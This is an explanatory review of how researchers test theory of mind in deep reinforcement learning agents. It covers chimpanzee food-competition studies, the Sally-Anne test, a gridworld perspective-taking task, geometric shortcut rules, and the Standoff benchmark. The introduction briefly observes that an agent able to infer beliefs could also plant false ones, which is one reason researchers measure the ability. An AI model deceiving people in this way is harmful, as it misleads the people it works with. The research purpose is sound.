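# Testing for theory of mind in deep reinforcement learning agents

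## What it means for a trained agent to have a theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what another agent wants, knows, believes or intends, and to use that inference. The term comes from research on chimpanzees, and psychologists soon adopted it to study children. In the late 2010s, artificial intelligence researchers began to ask whether programs trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves its behaviour by trial and error, could have this ability. Such a program often shares its environment with other programs or people, and it may do better if it considers what they want and what they have seen. Researchers cannot tell from its score alone how it does this. In *Mind the Gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) warned that many reported successes could come from shortcuts, which are simpler rules that earn the reward without theory of mind. In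 *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) have since found that spurious cues are enough for up to 99% accuracy on some theory-of-mind tasks.

The most common reason for measuring theory of mind in agents is cooperation with humans. According to the review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, self-driving cars will have to infer the mental states of drivers and pedestrians to predict what they do. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) adds that a machine should be able to explain why people act as they do, which pattern recognition does not provide, and that this could help keep AI systems safe and in line with human values. An agent that can infer what a person believes is also better able to plant a false belief, so deception is another reason to measure the ability. Researchers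 can also use trained agents to study cognition. They can withhold language from a network to see how this affects its theory of mind, which, as Aru and colleagues point out, nobody may do to a child. They can then examine the network's internals and disable parts of it.

### How a deep reinforcement learning agent works

In this field, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act and giving it a number, called the reward, after each step. The agent isn't shown the right actions, so it has to find the ones that maximize its total reward by trial and error. The learning is called "deep" when a neural network with several layers chooses the actions.

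In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019) placed two simulated monkeys, one dominant and one subordinate, on a grid of at most 13 by 13 squares with a single piece of food. Only the subordinate learns. It earns 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant cannot see and loses 1,000 for eating food that the dominant can see, which stands in for the punishment a real animal would expect. Each step subtracts a tenth of a point, and the episode ends when the subordinate eats or after 100 steps. A subordinate that walks ten steps to unwatched food therefore finishes with about 999 points, one that eats watched food finishes with about −1,000, and one that keeps away until time runs out finishes with −10. Keeping away is the best choice when the dominant can see the food, and a poor one otherwise.

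At each step the agent receives an *observation*, which here is a set of maps made of zeros and ones that mark the positions of the animals and the food, and the direction the dominant faces. The subordinate sees only the half of the world in front of it, so the dominant disappears from the maps when the subordinate turns its back on it. The observation then leaves out part of the true situation, which is called *partial observability*, and the agent must remember or guess the rest. The network therefore has a memory layer of 128 cells whose activity carries over from one step to the next. The network's *hidden state* is all of its internal activity, including this memory. "Hidden" means only that the activity lies between the network's input and output.

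The *policy* is the function that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. The network estimates the total reward that will follow each of five actions (a move in one of four directions, or no move), and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Early in training the agent always acts at random instead, and later it does so one time in ten, so that it comes across outcomes it would otherwise miss. Training adjusts the network's connections over 20 million steps to bring the estimates closer to the rewards the agent collects. The network gets no separate signal that the dominant sees anything, so the dominant's view affects learning only through the reward.

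Suppose the dominant learned too. *Self-play* means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with the partners it trained alongside. Partners that have only met each other can develop private habits. For example, the dominant might always look north first, and the subordinate might come to rely on that. *Cross-play* brings together agents that trained separately, so these habits no longer help. An agent that does well in self-play but badly in cross-play has probably learned one partner's routine and little about partners in general.

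### From purposes to beliefs about beliefs

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" and defined an individual as having one if he "imputes mental states to himself and others". They called this system of inferences a theory because no one can observe mental states directly and because the system can be used to predict behaviour.

Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched short films of a human actor struggling to reach bananas that were overhead, outside the cage, or behind a box, which in the last film was weighed down with cement blocks. After each film she chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem with the cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that Sarah understood what the actor wanted and assumed that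 he knew how to get it. But they noted that she could instead have been completing a sequence familiar from her own life, or picking what she would have done in the actor's place. The second explanation, which they called empathy, credits her with understanding the actor's purpose but not what he knew. They conceded that this first experiment could not decide between the explanations.

Inferring what an agent wants is thus different from inferring what it knows, and later tests make finer distinctions. The table gives an example of each state that an observer might attribute to a dominant animal in a single scene with a banana and two boxes.

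| Mental state | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal or desire | It wants the banana. |
| Intention | It is on its way to open the left box. |
| Perception | It can see the left box from where it stands. |
| Knowledge | It watched the banana go into the left box, where the banana still is. |
| True belief | It expects the banana in the left box and is right, perhaps by luck. |
| False belief | It still expects the banana in the left box after someone has moved it unseen. |
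| Belief about a belief | It thinks that its rival expects the banana in the left box. |

The last kind can nest further (Mary knows that John thinks he will win), though Premack and Woodruff estimate that people become uncomfortable at about four steps. Children acquire the simpler kinds first. According to the developmental research that Aru and colleagues cite, children first understand that people want different things, then that people believe different things, then that someone without access to a fact won't know it, and later that someone can hold a false belief. Aru and colleagues suggest that children understand desires early because desires show so plainly in behaviour.

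A test of one mental state therefore gives little evidence about the others. *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021) reviews 21 tasks from research on humans and animals and sorts them by the state involved: preference, perception, intent, knowledge, belief or deception, with a separate group for tasks that fit none of these. Similarly, *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016) notes that many researchers who doubt that any nonhuman species attributes false beliefs still think it an open question whether some species understand seeing.

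### The Sally-Anne test

The best-known test concerns false belief. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, adapted it from a puppet play that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner had published two years before. A doll called Sally puts a marble in one place and leaves the room. While she is away, a second doll, Anne, moves the marble somewhere else. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is where she left it. Typically developing children answer correctly at around age four.

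The test works only because Anne moves the marble. If she had left it alone, a child could answer correctly by naming the marble's real location, without considering what Sally believes. Once the marble has moved, Sally's *belief state* (what she takes to be true at that moment, correctly or not) and the actual state of the room lead to different answers. The same applies to tests of artificial agents, because an agent that simply acts on its own information will seem to understand what others believe as long as they all have the same information.

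A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the child may have failed to follow the story or to remember the two locations. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control that the psychologist Debbie Zaitchik devised in 1990. Sally photographs the marble's original location, Anne moves the marble, and the child must say where it will appear in the picture. This story is about as difficult, but the child does not have to work out anyone's belief. With trained agents, right answers need the most care, because an agent may meet its test situation thousands of times in training, whereas children do not learn about beliefs by hearing the Sally-Anne story that often. Researchers therefore prefer a *held-out test*, which uses kinds of situation or partner that were absent from training.

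### Penn and Povinelli's definition

Premack and Woodruff's definition does not say what would count as evidence. In 2007 the comparative psychologists Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli proposed a stricter one, which Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental design and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind*, restate for artificial agents. Having a theory of mind means having a function, call it *f*, that an agent uses to infer the mental state of another:

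*m* = *f*(*p*)

Here *p* is what the agent has perceived and *m* is its estimate of what the other wants, knows or believes. The function *f* may use only *p*, since no agent has direct access to another's mind. The definition does not specify how a brain or a network computes *f*. Behaviour is evidence that an agent has *f* only if it shows the agent doing something it could not have done without *f*.

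The alternative is a *behaviour rule*, which links observable cues directly to an action with no inference about a mind in between. Michelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with western scrub-jays, birds that hide food and tend to hide it again elsewhere if a competitor was watching. They even keep track of which competitor witnessed which hiding place. One explanation is that the jay infers "Polly knows there is food here". Another is that it retains something like "Polly's head was oriented towards this particular cache" and moves any food for which that holds. Both require memory, and both tell one bird from another. They also lead to the same behaviour, so by Penn and Povinelli's standard the re-hiding is no evidence for *f*, however clever it looks. (Whether any purely behavioural test could meet the standard is a matter of dispute.)

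There may be intermediate cases. In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, Butterfill and Apperly (2013) argue that a creature could, within limits, track others' perceptions and beliefs, including false beliefs, without representing them as beliefs. A trained network might well do something similar. Its designers have no reason to expect what it learns to match the terms psychologists use.

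### Acting, carrying and using

Studies of trained agents often run together three questions that have different answers.

Behaviour can show whether an agent acts as if it knew another's mind. In the monkey world, an experimenter varies the positions of the animals and the food and records whether the subordinate goes for the food only when the dominant cannot see it. However, the scrub-jays show that a positive result establishes little.

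Researchers usually use a *linear probe* to test whether an agent's hidden state carries the relevant information. The probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from the hidden state. The experimenter records the network's internal activity at many moments and labels each one, for instance with whether the food was in the dominant's view. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the sum passes a threshold. If it does well on moments it was not fitted to, the hidden state contains the information in a form simple enough for a linear classifier to extract. The policy might still ignore that information, since networks retain a good deal that has no effect on what they do.

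Testing whether the agent uses the information requires an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the hidden state to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Aru and colleagues recommend first locating the part of the network that seems to represent another agent and then removing it. If the agent still solves the task, it was probably relying on a shortcut, or at least did not need that part. Language models can also have information without using it. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a model may correctly infer what a character believes and then fail to apply this when it predicts what the character will do. That evidence comes from the models' answers and not from their hidden states, but the failure is of the same kind.

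Even three positive answers would not quite satisfy Penn and Povinelli. A jay might store and use a record of Polly's head direction, and that record might match what Polly knows in every situation anyone has tried. An experimenter who probes the jay for "Polly knows" would then find a match, even if the jay tracks only head direction. To tell the two apart, the experimenter needs situations in which Polly's head direction does not match what Polly knows.

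### Dedicated modules and reward alone

How an agent acquired its abilities affects which of these questions are open. Some researchers build in the ability to model others. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet solely to predict what other agents will do from their past behaviour. As Labash and colleagues note, ToMnet learned from correct answers supplied in training, observed its whole world and took no actions in it.

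Other designs attach a module of this sort to an agent that does act. A recent one appears in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), where zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a partner never met in training, with no further training. The setting is Overcooked, a cooking game. The designers draw up a list of possible intentions, such as picking up an onion from the pile, and the game supplies the true label for each, *c* = 1 if the intention is present and *c* = 0 if it is absent. A separate network outputs a probability *q* for each intention, and training reduces the error

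−[*c* log *q* + (1 − *c*) log(1 − *q*)],

which is small when *q* is close to the true label. Additions of this general type do seem to help. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) cites four earlier studies in which explicit models of others' beliefs improved agents' performance in cooperative or adversarial games.

The second question is largely settled in advance for a module that predicts well, because its designers chose which mental states it should represent and trained it until it did. Researchers still have to show that the rest of the agent uses the module's output. For an agent trained on reward alone, like the subordinate monkey, all three questions remain open. It was not explicitly trained to represent anyone's view or belief, and if it does, it learned to because doing so increased its reward.

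Researchers do not yet understand well when a theory of mind would benefit an agent. Aru and colleagues doubt that any simple reward would necessarily produce one. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Optimistic Beliefs Emerge in a Sequential Dilemma*, used a mathematical model in which strategies compete and spread through a population. Strategies that reason about others' minds came to prevail, provided that the agents had limited rationality and were uncertain about higher gains later in the game. But these strategies were available from the outset and only had to outcompete the others. A network that starts from random connections has to construct the ability first, and may find an easier alternative on the way.

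## The food-competition test and the geometric rule that can pass it

The monkey world that Labash and colleagues built imitates experiments with chimpanzees. When two chimpanzees can reach the same food, the higher-ranking one almost always gets it. Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, used this rivalry to test whether the lower-ranking animal knows what the other can see (conspecifics are members of the same species). In earlier experiments, chimpanzees had to communicate with humans about food, and they did badly. They begged as readily from a person with a bucket over his head as from one who could see them. Hare and colleagues thought these tasks were unnatural, because chimpanzees normally compete for food and almost never show one another where it is.

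### What the chimpanzees did

A subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee waited on opposite sides of a room that held two pieces of food. One piece lay in the open, and the other lay on the subordinate's side of a small barrier, where the dominant could not see it. The experimenters released the subordinate slightly early, so that it had to choose before it could react to the dominant's movements. Subordinates took the hidden piece significantly more often than the visible one. *Chimpanzee social cognition* (Call, 2001) describes a control in which a transparent barrier replaced the opaque one. The dominant could now see both pieces, and the subordinates' preference disappeared, which would not have happened if they had simply liked food beside a barrier.

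That experiment concerned what the dominant could see at the time. In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) studied what it had seen earlier. They hid one piece of food behind one of two cloth bags, always on the subordinate's side, while the subordinate watched. In the uninformed condition, the dominant's door stayed closed during the hiding. In the misinformed condition, the dominant watched the hiding, but the experimenters then closed its door and moved the food to the other bag. Each condition had a control in which the dominant saw everything. The dominant's door was always shut when the subordinate chose, so in every condition the subordinate saw two bags, a piece of food and a closed door.

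The nine subordinates obtained significantly more food when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed than in the matching controls. They did not improve over the four sessions, which is evidence that they did not learn the answer during the experiment. In a second experiment, the dominant always watched the food being hidden, but on some trials the experimenters then replaced it with another dominant that had not watched. Subordinates obtained more food against the replacement, so they seemed to remember which individual had seen what.

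The misinformed condition resembles a Sally-Anne test without words, but it demands less, because the subordinate only has to register that the dominant missed the last move, not work out that the dominant expects the food behind the first bag. Hare and colleagues credited chimpanzees with tracking what others have and have not seen, but not with understanding that others hold false beliefs. They suggested that a chimpanzee may use a "rewind strategy", in which it recalls what its rival saw and acts as if the rival were seeing it now.

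Their third experiment failed. Subordinates showed no preference between two hidden pieces of food, only one of which the dominant had seen in its current place. Hare and colleagues attributed this to the dominants, many of which had started following the subordinate to whichever bag it approached. The dominants did this in 34% of trials, which made what they had seen irrelevant. The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results.

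Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, objected to how Hare and colleagues had measured success in the first study. A subordinate may get the hidden piece only because the dominant has already taken the visible one, so the relevant measure is which piece the subordinate goes for first. In eight experiments with seven chimpanzees, Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli confirmed that subordinates obtained more hidden food, but did not find that subordinates reliably chose it first. Even the animals that tended to approach the hidden food did not distinguish barriers that blocked the rival's view from barriers that did not.

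The 2001 study has a similar weakness. A dominant that doesn't know where the food is will be slower to find it, so the subordinate may get more food even if it doesn't understand what the dominant knows. The subordinate's choice to set out for the food or hold back is better evidence. Subordinates held back significantly more often when the dominant had watched the hiding than when it was uninformed. In the misinformed condition, six of seven animals differed in the predicted direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation* (2007) attributes the laboratories' conflicting results to how they arranged the space, since some arrangements let chimpanzees succeed with strategies that involve no perspective taking. The test was already in dispute when researchers adapted it for artificial agents.

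### The version for trained agents

Labash and colleagues kept the competition but left out the barriers. The subordinate starts each episode in the leftmost column, facing east. The dominant and the food appear at random in different cells of a 5-by-5 area, and the dominant faces one of four directions. Both animals have a 180-degree field of view. The smaller of the two grids has 11 rows, which gives 11 × 25 × 24 × 4 = 26,400 possible starting positions. Over its 20 million training steps, the agent plays at least 200,000 episodes, so it meets each starting position at least seven times on average.

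The agent is a recurrent Q-network. "Recurrent" refers to its memory layer, and *Q* is its reward estimate for action *a* in situation *s*. The network computes this estimate in two parts:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *V*(*s*) + [*A*(*s*, *a*) − max *A*(*s*, *a*′)]

*V* is the value of the situation and *A* is the advantage of each action, with the maximum taken over all five actions. The bracket is zero for the best action and negative for the others, so *V* is the reward the agent expects if it acts as well as it can. In this task, *V* should be high when the dominant cannot see the food and close to zero when it can. The reward therefore pushes the network to separate the two cases but doesn't determine how.

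Labash and colleagues mainly wanted to know which point of view makes the task easier to learn. With map-like (allocentric) vision, the agent sees the world as if from a fixed camera overhead, and the input includes the compass direction each animal faces. With self-centred (egocentric) vision, everything appears relative to the agent, so the scene turns when the agent turns. Actions can also be allocentric (moving north, south, east or west) or egocentric (moving forward, backward, left or right). They trained agents with all four pairings of vision and action and tested each from every permitted starting position.

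The agent with self-centred vision and self-centred actions did best. It took the food in 93.38% of the trials where the dominant could not see it, and avoided it in 99.3% of those where the dominant could. With map-like vision and map-like actions the figures were 78.49% and 95.89%, and map-like vision with self-centred actions gave similar results. Self-centred vision with map-like actions was by far the worst pairing, since that agent took only 32.59% of the permitted food. (The preprint by Labash and colleagues assigned this last figure to the agent with map-like vision and actions, for which it had just reported 78.49%. The published paper corrects the label.)

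An agent that never reaches any food avoids 100% of the watched food, so a high avoidance score means little unless the agent also takes most of the permitted food. The best agent passes on both scores, but only in situations like those it trained on. The test used the same starting positions as training, so it was not a held-out test.

The worst pairing, self-centred vision with compass moves, probably failed at navigation. An agent that sees food straight ahead but can only move by compass direction has to know which way it is facing, and self-centred vision does not show this. In principle it could keep track, because it always starts facing east and turns to face the way it moves, but it would have to learn to use its memory for this. With self-centred actions it can just go forward. This also explains why an early version of the study, in which agents had only compass moves, favoured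 map-like vision.

To separate the decision from the navigation, Labash and colleagues removed the memory layer and trained the network on correct answers. Given only the first moment of an episode, the network had to output whether the food was in the dominant's view. They trained it on 80% of the starting positions and tested it on the rest. This time map-like vision did better, exceeding 90% accuracy after four passes through the data and becoming almost perfect after twenty, when self-centred vision had reached about 83%. It can thus be easier for a network to judge what the dominant sees from a map, but easier to act on that judgement from its own viewpoint, a difference that neither experiment would have shown alone.

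### What the linear decoder found

For each of the four agents trained on reward, Labash and colleagues also fitted a linear probe at every layer to predict whether the dominant could see the food. The probes succeeded for three of the four agents. Accuracy rose through the layers, was high at the memory layer and fell slightly near the output.

This rise reflects real computation, because the raw input contains everything needed to answer the question but not in a form that a weighted sum can use. Food far to the east should count towards "seen" when the dominant faces east and against it when the dominant faces west. A fixed weight cannot change sign with the dominant's direction, so an earlier layer has to combine direction and position.

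However, the decoder would work equally well on an agent that reconstructed the dominant's view and on one that compared a few coordinates. Labash and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden state to check that the policy uses the decoded information. Probes also need their own controls, which later work supplies.

### Why "level 0"

Psychologists distinguish two levels of perspective taking. At level 1, one individual works out whether another can see or knows about an object. At level 2, it also works out how the object looks to the other. The agents' behaviour matched level 1, but the agents had practised the same task for thousands of episodes, while children and chimpanzees pass such tests without training. Labash and colleagues therefore called the result "level 0", which they define as level 1 behaviour after extensive training.

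This label describes how an agent acquired its behaviour, so a level 0 agent could in principle still reconstruct another's view. Labash and colleagues judged that their agents used simpler cues instead, because the reward gave them no reason to reconstruct anything beyond whether one item was in view. But they defended the result against the objection that the agents had merely learned to convert coordinates. They argued that mammalian brains also convert between self-centred and map-like coordinates, and that this may support basic perspective taking in animals. That may be right, but it would only make the coordinate rule a possible ingredient of perspective taking, not an inference about a mind.

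### The rule in coordinates

A small example shows how little the agent needs. Let *x* increase to the east and *y* to the north. Put the dominant at (7, 6) and the food at (9, 3). A dominant that faces east sees everything with a larger *x* than its own, however far north or south it lies. The food's *x* is 9 and the dominant's is 7, so the dominant sees it. Each of the other directions also takes one subtraction:

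| Dominant faces | Calculation | Sign | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 9 − 7 = 2 | positive: food in view | avoid |
| West | 7 − 9 = −2 | negative: food not in view | take |
| North | 3 − 6 = −3 | negative: food not in view | take |
| South | 6 − 3 = 3 | positive: food in view | avoid |

A single formula covers all four cases. Write the dominant's direction as (*d*ₓ, *d*ᵧ), which is (1, 0) for east, (−1, 0) for west, (0, 1) for north and (0, −1) for south. With the food at (*x*_f, *y*_f) and the dominant at (*x*_d, *y*_d), compute

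*s* = (*x*_f − *x*_d) *d*ₓ + (*y*_f − *y*_d) *d*ᵧ

The agent should avoid the food if *s* is positive and take it if *s* is negative. If *s* is zero, the food lies on the edge of the dominant's field of view, and the agent can learn from the reward whether that counts as seen. The formula also works for an agent with self-centred vision, because when the scene turns, the positions and the dominant's direction turn together and *s* stays the same.

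This is a behaviour rule, but in a world without walls it gives the same answer as perspective taking in every possible arrangement. Even if an agent scores 100%, no test in that world can show whether it uses the rule or works out what the dominant sees. An even simpler rule was enough for the simplest version that Labash and colleagues tried. The food and the dominant never changed places, so the correct choice depended only on which way the dominant faced: two of the four directions meant "go" and the other two meant "stay away". Agents with either kind of vision learned this almost perfectly.

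The formula can fail when an opaque block is added. Suppose the dominant is at (7, 6) facing east, the food is at (9, 6), and the block is at (8, 6), directly between them. The formula gives *s* = 2, so an agent that follows it stays away. But the dominant cannot see through the block, so the agent should take the food, which is worth 1,000 points. If the block is at (8, 2) instead, the dominant can see the food and the agent should stay away, but *s* is still 2. A rule that uses only the positions of the dominant and the food and the dominant's direction therefore cannot be right in both cases.

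An agent that trained with walls could learn to avoid the food if it is in front of the dominant and no block lies on the line between them. This rule is longer but still geometric. It would fail with a transparent block, just as the transparent barrier would have exposed a chimpanzee that merely liked food near barriers, but the agent could learn that exception too if transparent blocks came up in training. Obstacles are therefore most informative when the agent first encounters them in the test.

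The 2001 chimpanzee experiments are harder to pass with such rules. When the subordinate chose, the dominant was behind a closed door and the visible scene was the same in every condition, so the subordinate could not tell the conditions apart using a rule about the present arrangement. It still could using a rule about the past, such as "avoid the food if this rival's door was open when the food last moved". Penn and Povinelli have proposed an improved test to deal with rules of this kind, and a benchmark called Standoff adapts it for trained agents.

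### Shortcuts in other tasks

Aru and colleagues use the monkey world as their main example of a general problem. (Aru, Labash and Vicente worked on both papers, so part of the criticism is of their own result.) Researchers can build a program that plays Go by training it on Go, but they cannot do the same for theory of mind, because no task unequivocally requires it. They choose tasks that seem to require it, usually because people would use it to solve them, but the agent may find a shortcut. Networks do this even in object recognition, where they sometimes identify an object by its background.

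Aru and colleagues list five kinds of task and a shortcut that the agents might have used in each, but they do not claim that the agents did so.

| Task | What researchers hope the agent does | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding food that a dominant agent can see | Takes the dominant's perspective | Combine both animals' positions and directions with the position of the food |
| Watching a simulated false-belief test | Tells agents' internal states apart to predict where they will go | Use positions and distances |
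| Games in which each player cooperates or defects | Predicts the other player's policy | Tit-for-tat: repeat the other player's last move |
| Three agents covering three landmarks | Learns which landmark each of the others intends to cover | Rely on where agents and landmarks start |
| Hanabi, a card game in which players see every hand but their own | Forms beliefs about others' beliefs to give the best hints | Exploit statistical regularities in the game |

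The five entries vary in strength. The food task has an explicit rule that provably gives the right answer, and the researchers who ran the experiment believe their agents used something like it. Tit-for-tat is also a complete rule and is known to earn good payoffs. The landmark entry has a clear test, which is to keep the starting layout, have one partner head somewhere unexpected, and see whether the others adjust. For Hanabi, Aru and colleagues name no particular regularity and argue only that some must exist and that an agent could exploit them, which would be true of almost any game.

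For this reason they do not think a harder task alone solves the problem. They recommend open-ended environments, in which agents face many different situations and no single rule always works. Their example is XLand, a large simulated world whose tasks range from fully cooperative to fully competitive. Agents trained there learn complex strategies, but nobody knew whether these included theory of mind. Variety makes any one shortcut less useful to the agent. It also makes it harder for a researcher to write down the rule an agent might be following, which was easy in the monkey world.

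Aru and colleagues add that shortcuts are not always a sign of failure. People also rely on habits and general knowledge when they are busy with something else, and some psychologists distinguish a fast, inflexible system for understanding others from a slower, more flexible one that develops later. An agent that follows the coordinate rule may therefore have something in common with a distracted adult. But the adult can usually stop and think about what the other person sees, and the food-competition results give no sign that the agent can.

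## Benchmarks that hold out belief states

A subject can pass many food-competition tests by following a rule such as "avoid the food if this rival's door was open when the food last moved". Penn and Povinelli designed a version that subjects following such rules should fail. Michelson and colleagues describe the test as having three stages. In stage 1, the subject trains alone until it reliably goes for food. In stage 2, it competes with a dominant rival for two pieces of food, one larger than the other. The rival sees everything and always takes the larger piece, so the subject must learn to go for the smaller one to continue. Stage 3 consists of at least eight new situations, which differ only in when the experimenters place or move the food, block the rival's view and release the animals.

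In the "partially uninformed" situation, for example, the rival watches the experimenters hide the small piece, but they block its view before hiding the large one. The rival heads for the small piece because it doesn't know of any other. The subject should take the large piece, which it learned to leave alone in stage 2. Stage 3 also includes a "misinformed" situation like the one in the chimpanzee experiments.

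During stages 1 and 2, a subject could do well either by following a simple rule (take the large piece when alone and the small piece when a rival is there) or by working out what the rival knows. The two strategies lead to different choices only when the rival misses something, so further testing with a fully informed rival could not reveal which one the subject uses.

The new situations have to stay out of training, though, because a subject that trained on them could learn another rule for each one it got wrong, as the agents in the monkey world could. Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Standoff* that the number of situations matters too. The rival acts on its beliefs, which depend on many events that can happen in many orders, so a subject is very unlikely to score well across all the situations unless its reasoning generalises.

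This argument is only about likelihood, because a subject might find a behaviour rule that works everywhere, such as "the rival goes to wherever it last had a clear view of the large piece". But to follow this rule, the subject would have to keep a record of what its rival last saw, even after that information was out of date, and such a record serves much the same purpose as an estimate of the rival's belief.

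### Five boxes, two treats and a rival

Standoff turns Penn and Povinelli's design into a benchmark for artificial agents. The learning agent, or player, faces a rival on an eight-by-eight grid with five boxes between them. At first neither can move. Two treats of different sizes appear one after the other, and each disappears into a box. Up to two swaps may follow, in which a treat moves to another box and is briefly visible there. At times an opaque wall, which the player can see, blocks the rival's view of the boxes. Then both can move. The boxes are closer to the rival, so if both choose the same box, the rival wins. Two related benchmarks, BIB and AGENT, also use unfamiliar test situations, but in those the network watches an agent and judges whether its behaviour is expected.

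Curtains keep the player and the rival from seeing where the other is heading. This avoids a problem in the chimpanzee experiments, where dominants sometimes followed the subordinate to whichever bag it approached. Standoff is also harder than those experiments because the boxes hide the treats from the player too, so it has to remember where they are. The subordinate chimpanzees could always see the food.

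The rival is a short program that does not learn. It stores where it last saw each treat and assumes that nothing changes while the wall is up. It goes to the box where it last saw the large treat. If it has never seen the large treat, it goes to where it last saw the small one, and if it has seen neither, it goes to a default box. The researchers can therefore read the rival's belief state from its memory and know exactly what it will do, which is not possible with a chimpanzee.

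The rival can have a true belief about where a treat is, a false belief or, if it never saw the treat, no belief. With two treats, that makes nine combinations. Michelson and colleagues write each one as a pair of letters, with a capital for the large treat and a lower-case letter for the small one. Tt is a fully informed rival, and Nf is a rival that has never seen the large treat and is wrong about the small one. The trials also come in versions without a rival, which they sort by what a rival would have believed. These versions serve the same purpose as the photograph in the control for the Sally-Anne test, because the player must still track the treats but not anyone's beliefs.

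The rival may see zero, one or two of the placements. There are six possibilities for swaps: no swap, one swap that the rival sees or misses, or two swaps of which it sees zero, one or two. Together these give 3 × 6 = 18 basic types. Special cases, such as a swap in which the treats exchange places, bring the total to 66, and details of order, such as which treat comes first, bring it to 296 event orders. Varying the timing and the boxes, and including versions with and without a rival, produces 47,040 trials.

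### A trial in which the smaller treat is the right choice

The boxes are numbered 1 to 5. The wall goes up, and the large treat goes into box 2. The wall comes down, and the rival watches the small treat go into box 4. Then the wall goes up again and the treats are swapped, so the large treat is now in box 4 and the small one is in box 2.

The rival has never seen the large treat and expects the small one in box 4, so it goes there and gets the large treat by accident. The player should therefore take the small treat from box 2. If the player went for the large treat whenever its rival had never seen it, it would go to box 4 and end up with nothing.

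A different last event can change the answer:

| Last event | What the rival expects | Where the rival goes | Best choice for the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Small treat in box 4 | Box 4, which holds the small treat | Large treat in box 2 |
| The treats exchange places, unseen by the rival | Small treat in box 4 | Box 4, which holds the large treat | Small treat in box 2 |
| The small treat moves to box 5, unseen by the rival | Small treat in box 4 | Box 4, which is empty | Large treat in box 2 |
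| The large treat moves to box 5 while the rival watches | Large treat in box 5, small treat in box 4 | Box 5, which holds the large treat | Small treat in box 4 |

A player that always takes the small treat when a rival is present is right in two of these four trials. A player that takes the large treat if the rival has never seen it, and otherwise the small one, is right in three, and fails only when the treats exchange places. A player that works out which box the rival will choose is right in all four. The two trials with an unseen last event both belong to the combination Nf but have opposite answers, so identifying the combination is not enough to determine which treat to take.

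### The training method

The experiments in *Standoff* used supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. The network received a recording of five time steps, ending when the player and rival were free to move, and learned from the correct answers to output the best of the five boxes. It never moved through the grid or earned a reward. The results therefore concern what a network can learn about a rival's beliefs and are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning agents.

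The environment itself does support reinforcement learning. Michelson and colleagues, who introduced it in 2022, required the large treat to be worth more than *n* times as much as the small one, where *n* is the number of boxes. Otherwise, an agent that was unsure what its rival knew might do best by always settling for the small treat. With five boxes, a small treat worth 1 point and a large one worth 6, a blind guess has a one-in-five chance of finding the large treat. That chance alone is worth 6/5 = 1.2 points on average, more than a guaranteed small treat. They also suggested a small penalty for choosing an empty box, to make guessing less attractive.

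As of 2026, only one reinforcement learning result on Standoff seems to have been published. Michelson (2023), in *Theory of Mind*, reported that standard algorithms succeeded at a preliminary navigation task but none performed consistently on the tasks that measure theory of mind. This brief research summary gives no accuracies. An agent that fails these tasks might be unable to track what its rival believes, but it might equally have lost track of the treats or explored too little to find the right boxes.

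The supervised network had an easier task than an agent that learns from reward. It received the right answer after every trial, whereas such an agent receives only the reward for its own choice. The network also didn't have to navigate.

### Three experiments with one network

The network was a convolutional LSTM. Its convolutional part detects local patterns in the grid, and its LSTM (long short-term memory) part carries information from one time step to the next. It had no component designed to model a rival. For each training set, Michelson and colleagues trained three copies from different random starting points and averaged their results.

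Michelson and colleagues first trained the network on all the trials without a rival, all the trials with one, or both. It reached at least 97% accuracy on the kinds of trial it had trained on. The network can therefore represent a solution, but as they acknowledge, this is not evidence of theory of mind, because it could have memorised a separate rule for each type of situation. When they tested the network on other kinds of trial, it did well only where the choices it had learned were also correct.

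The mistakes of the network trained without a rival suggest that some of the difficulty had nothing to do with beliefs. Of the ten types of trial on which it did worst, nine began with the two treats swapping places. The networks trained with a rival also had trouble with these trials. The hardest included a second swap, which put both treats back where they started. A network that fails to track the treats' locations will choose the wrong box even if it represents the rival's beliefs correctly.

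Next, the researchers trained the network on only one of the nine combinations at a time, with or without a rival. It again mastered the combination it trained on. Surprisingly, most of the networks trained without a rival did badly when tested on the other combinations, also without a rival. The right answer in all of these trials is to take the large treat, and the trials differ in the order of events, so the networks must have learned something specific to the sequences they had seen. Poor results on an unfamiliar belief state can therefore come from unfamiliar events as well as from the belief.

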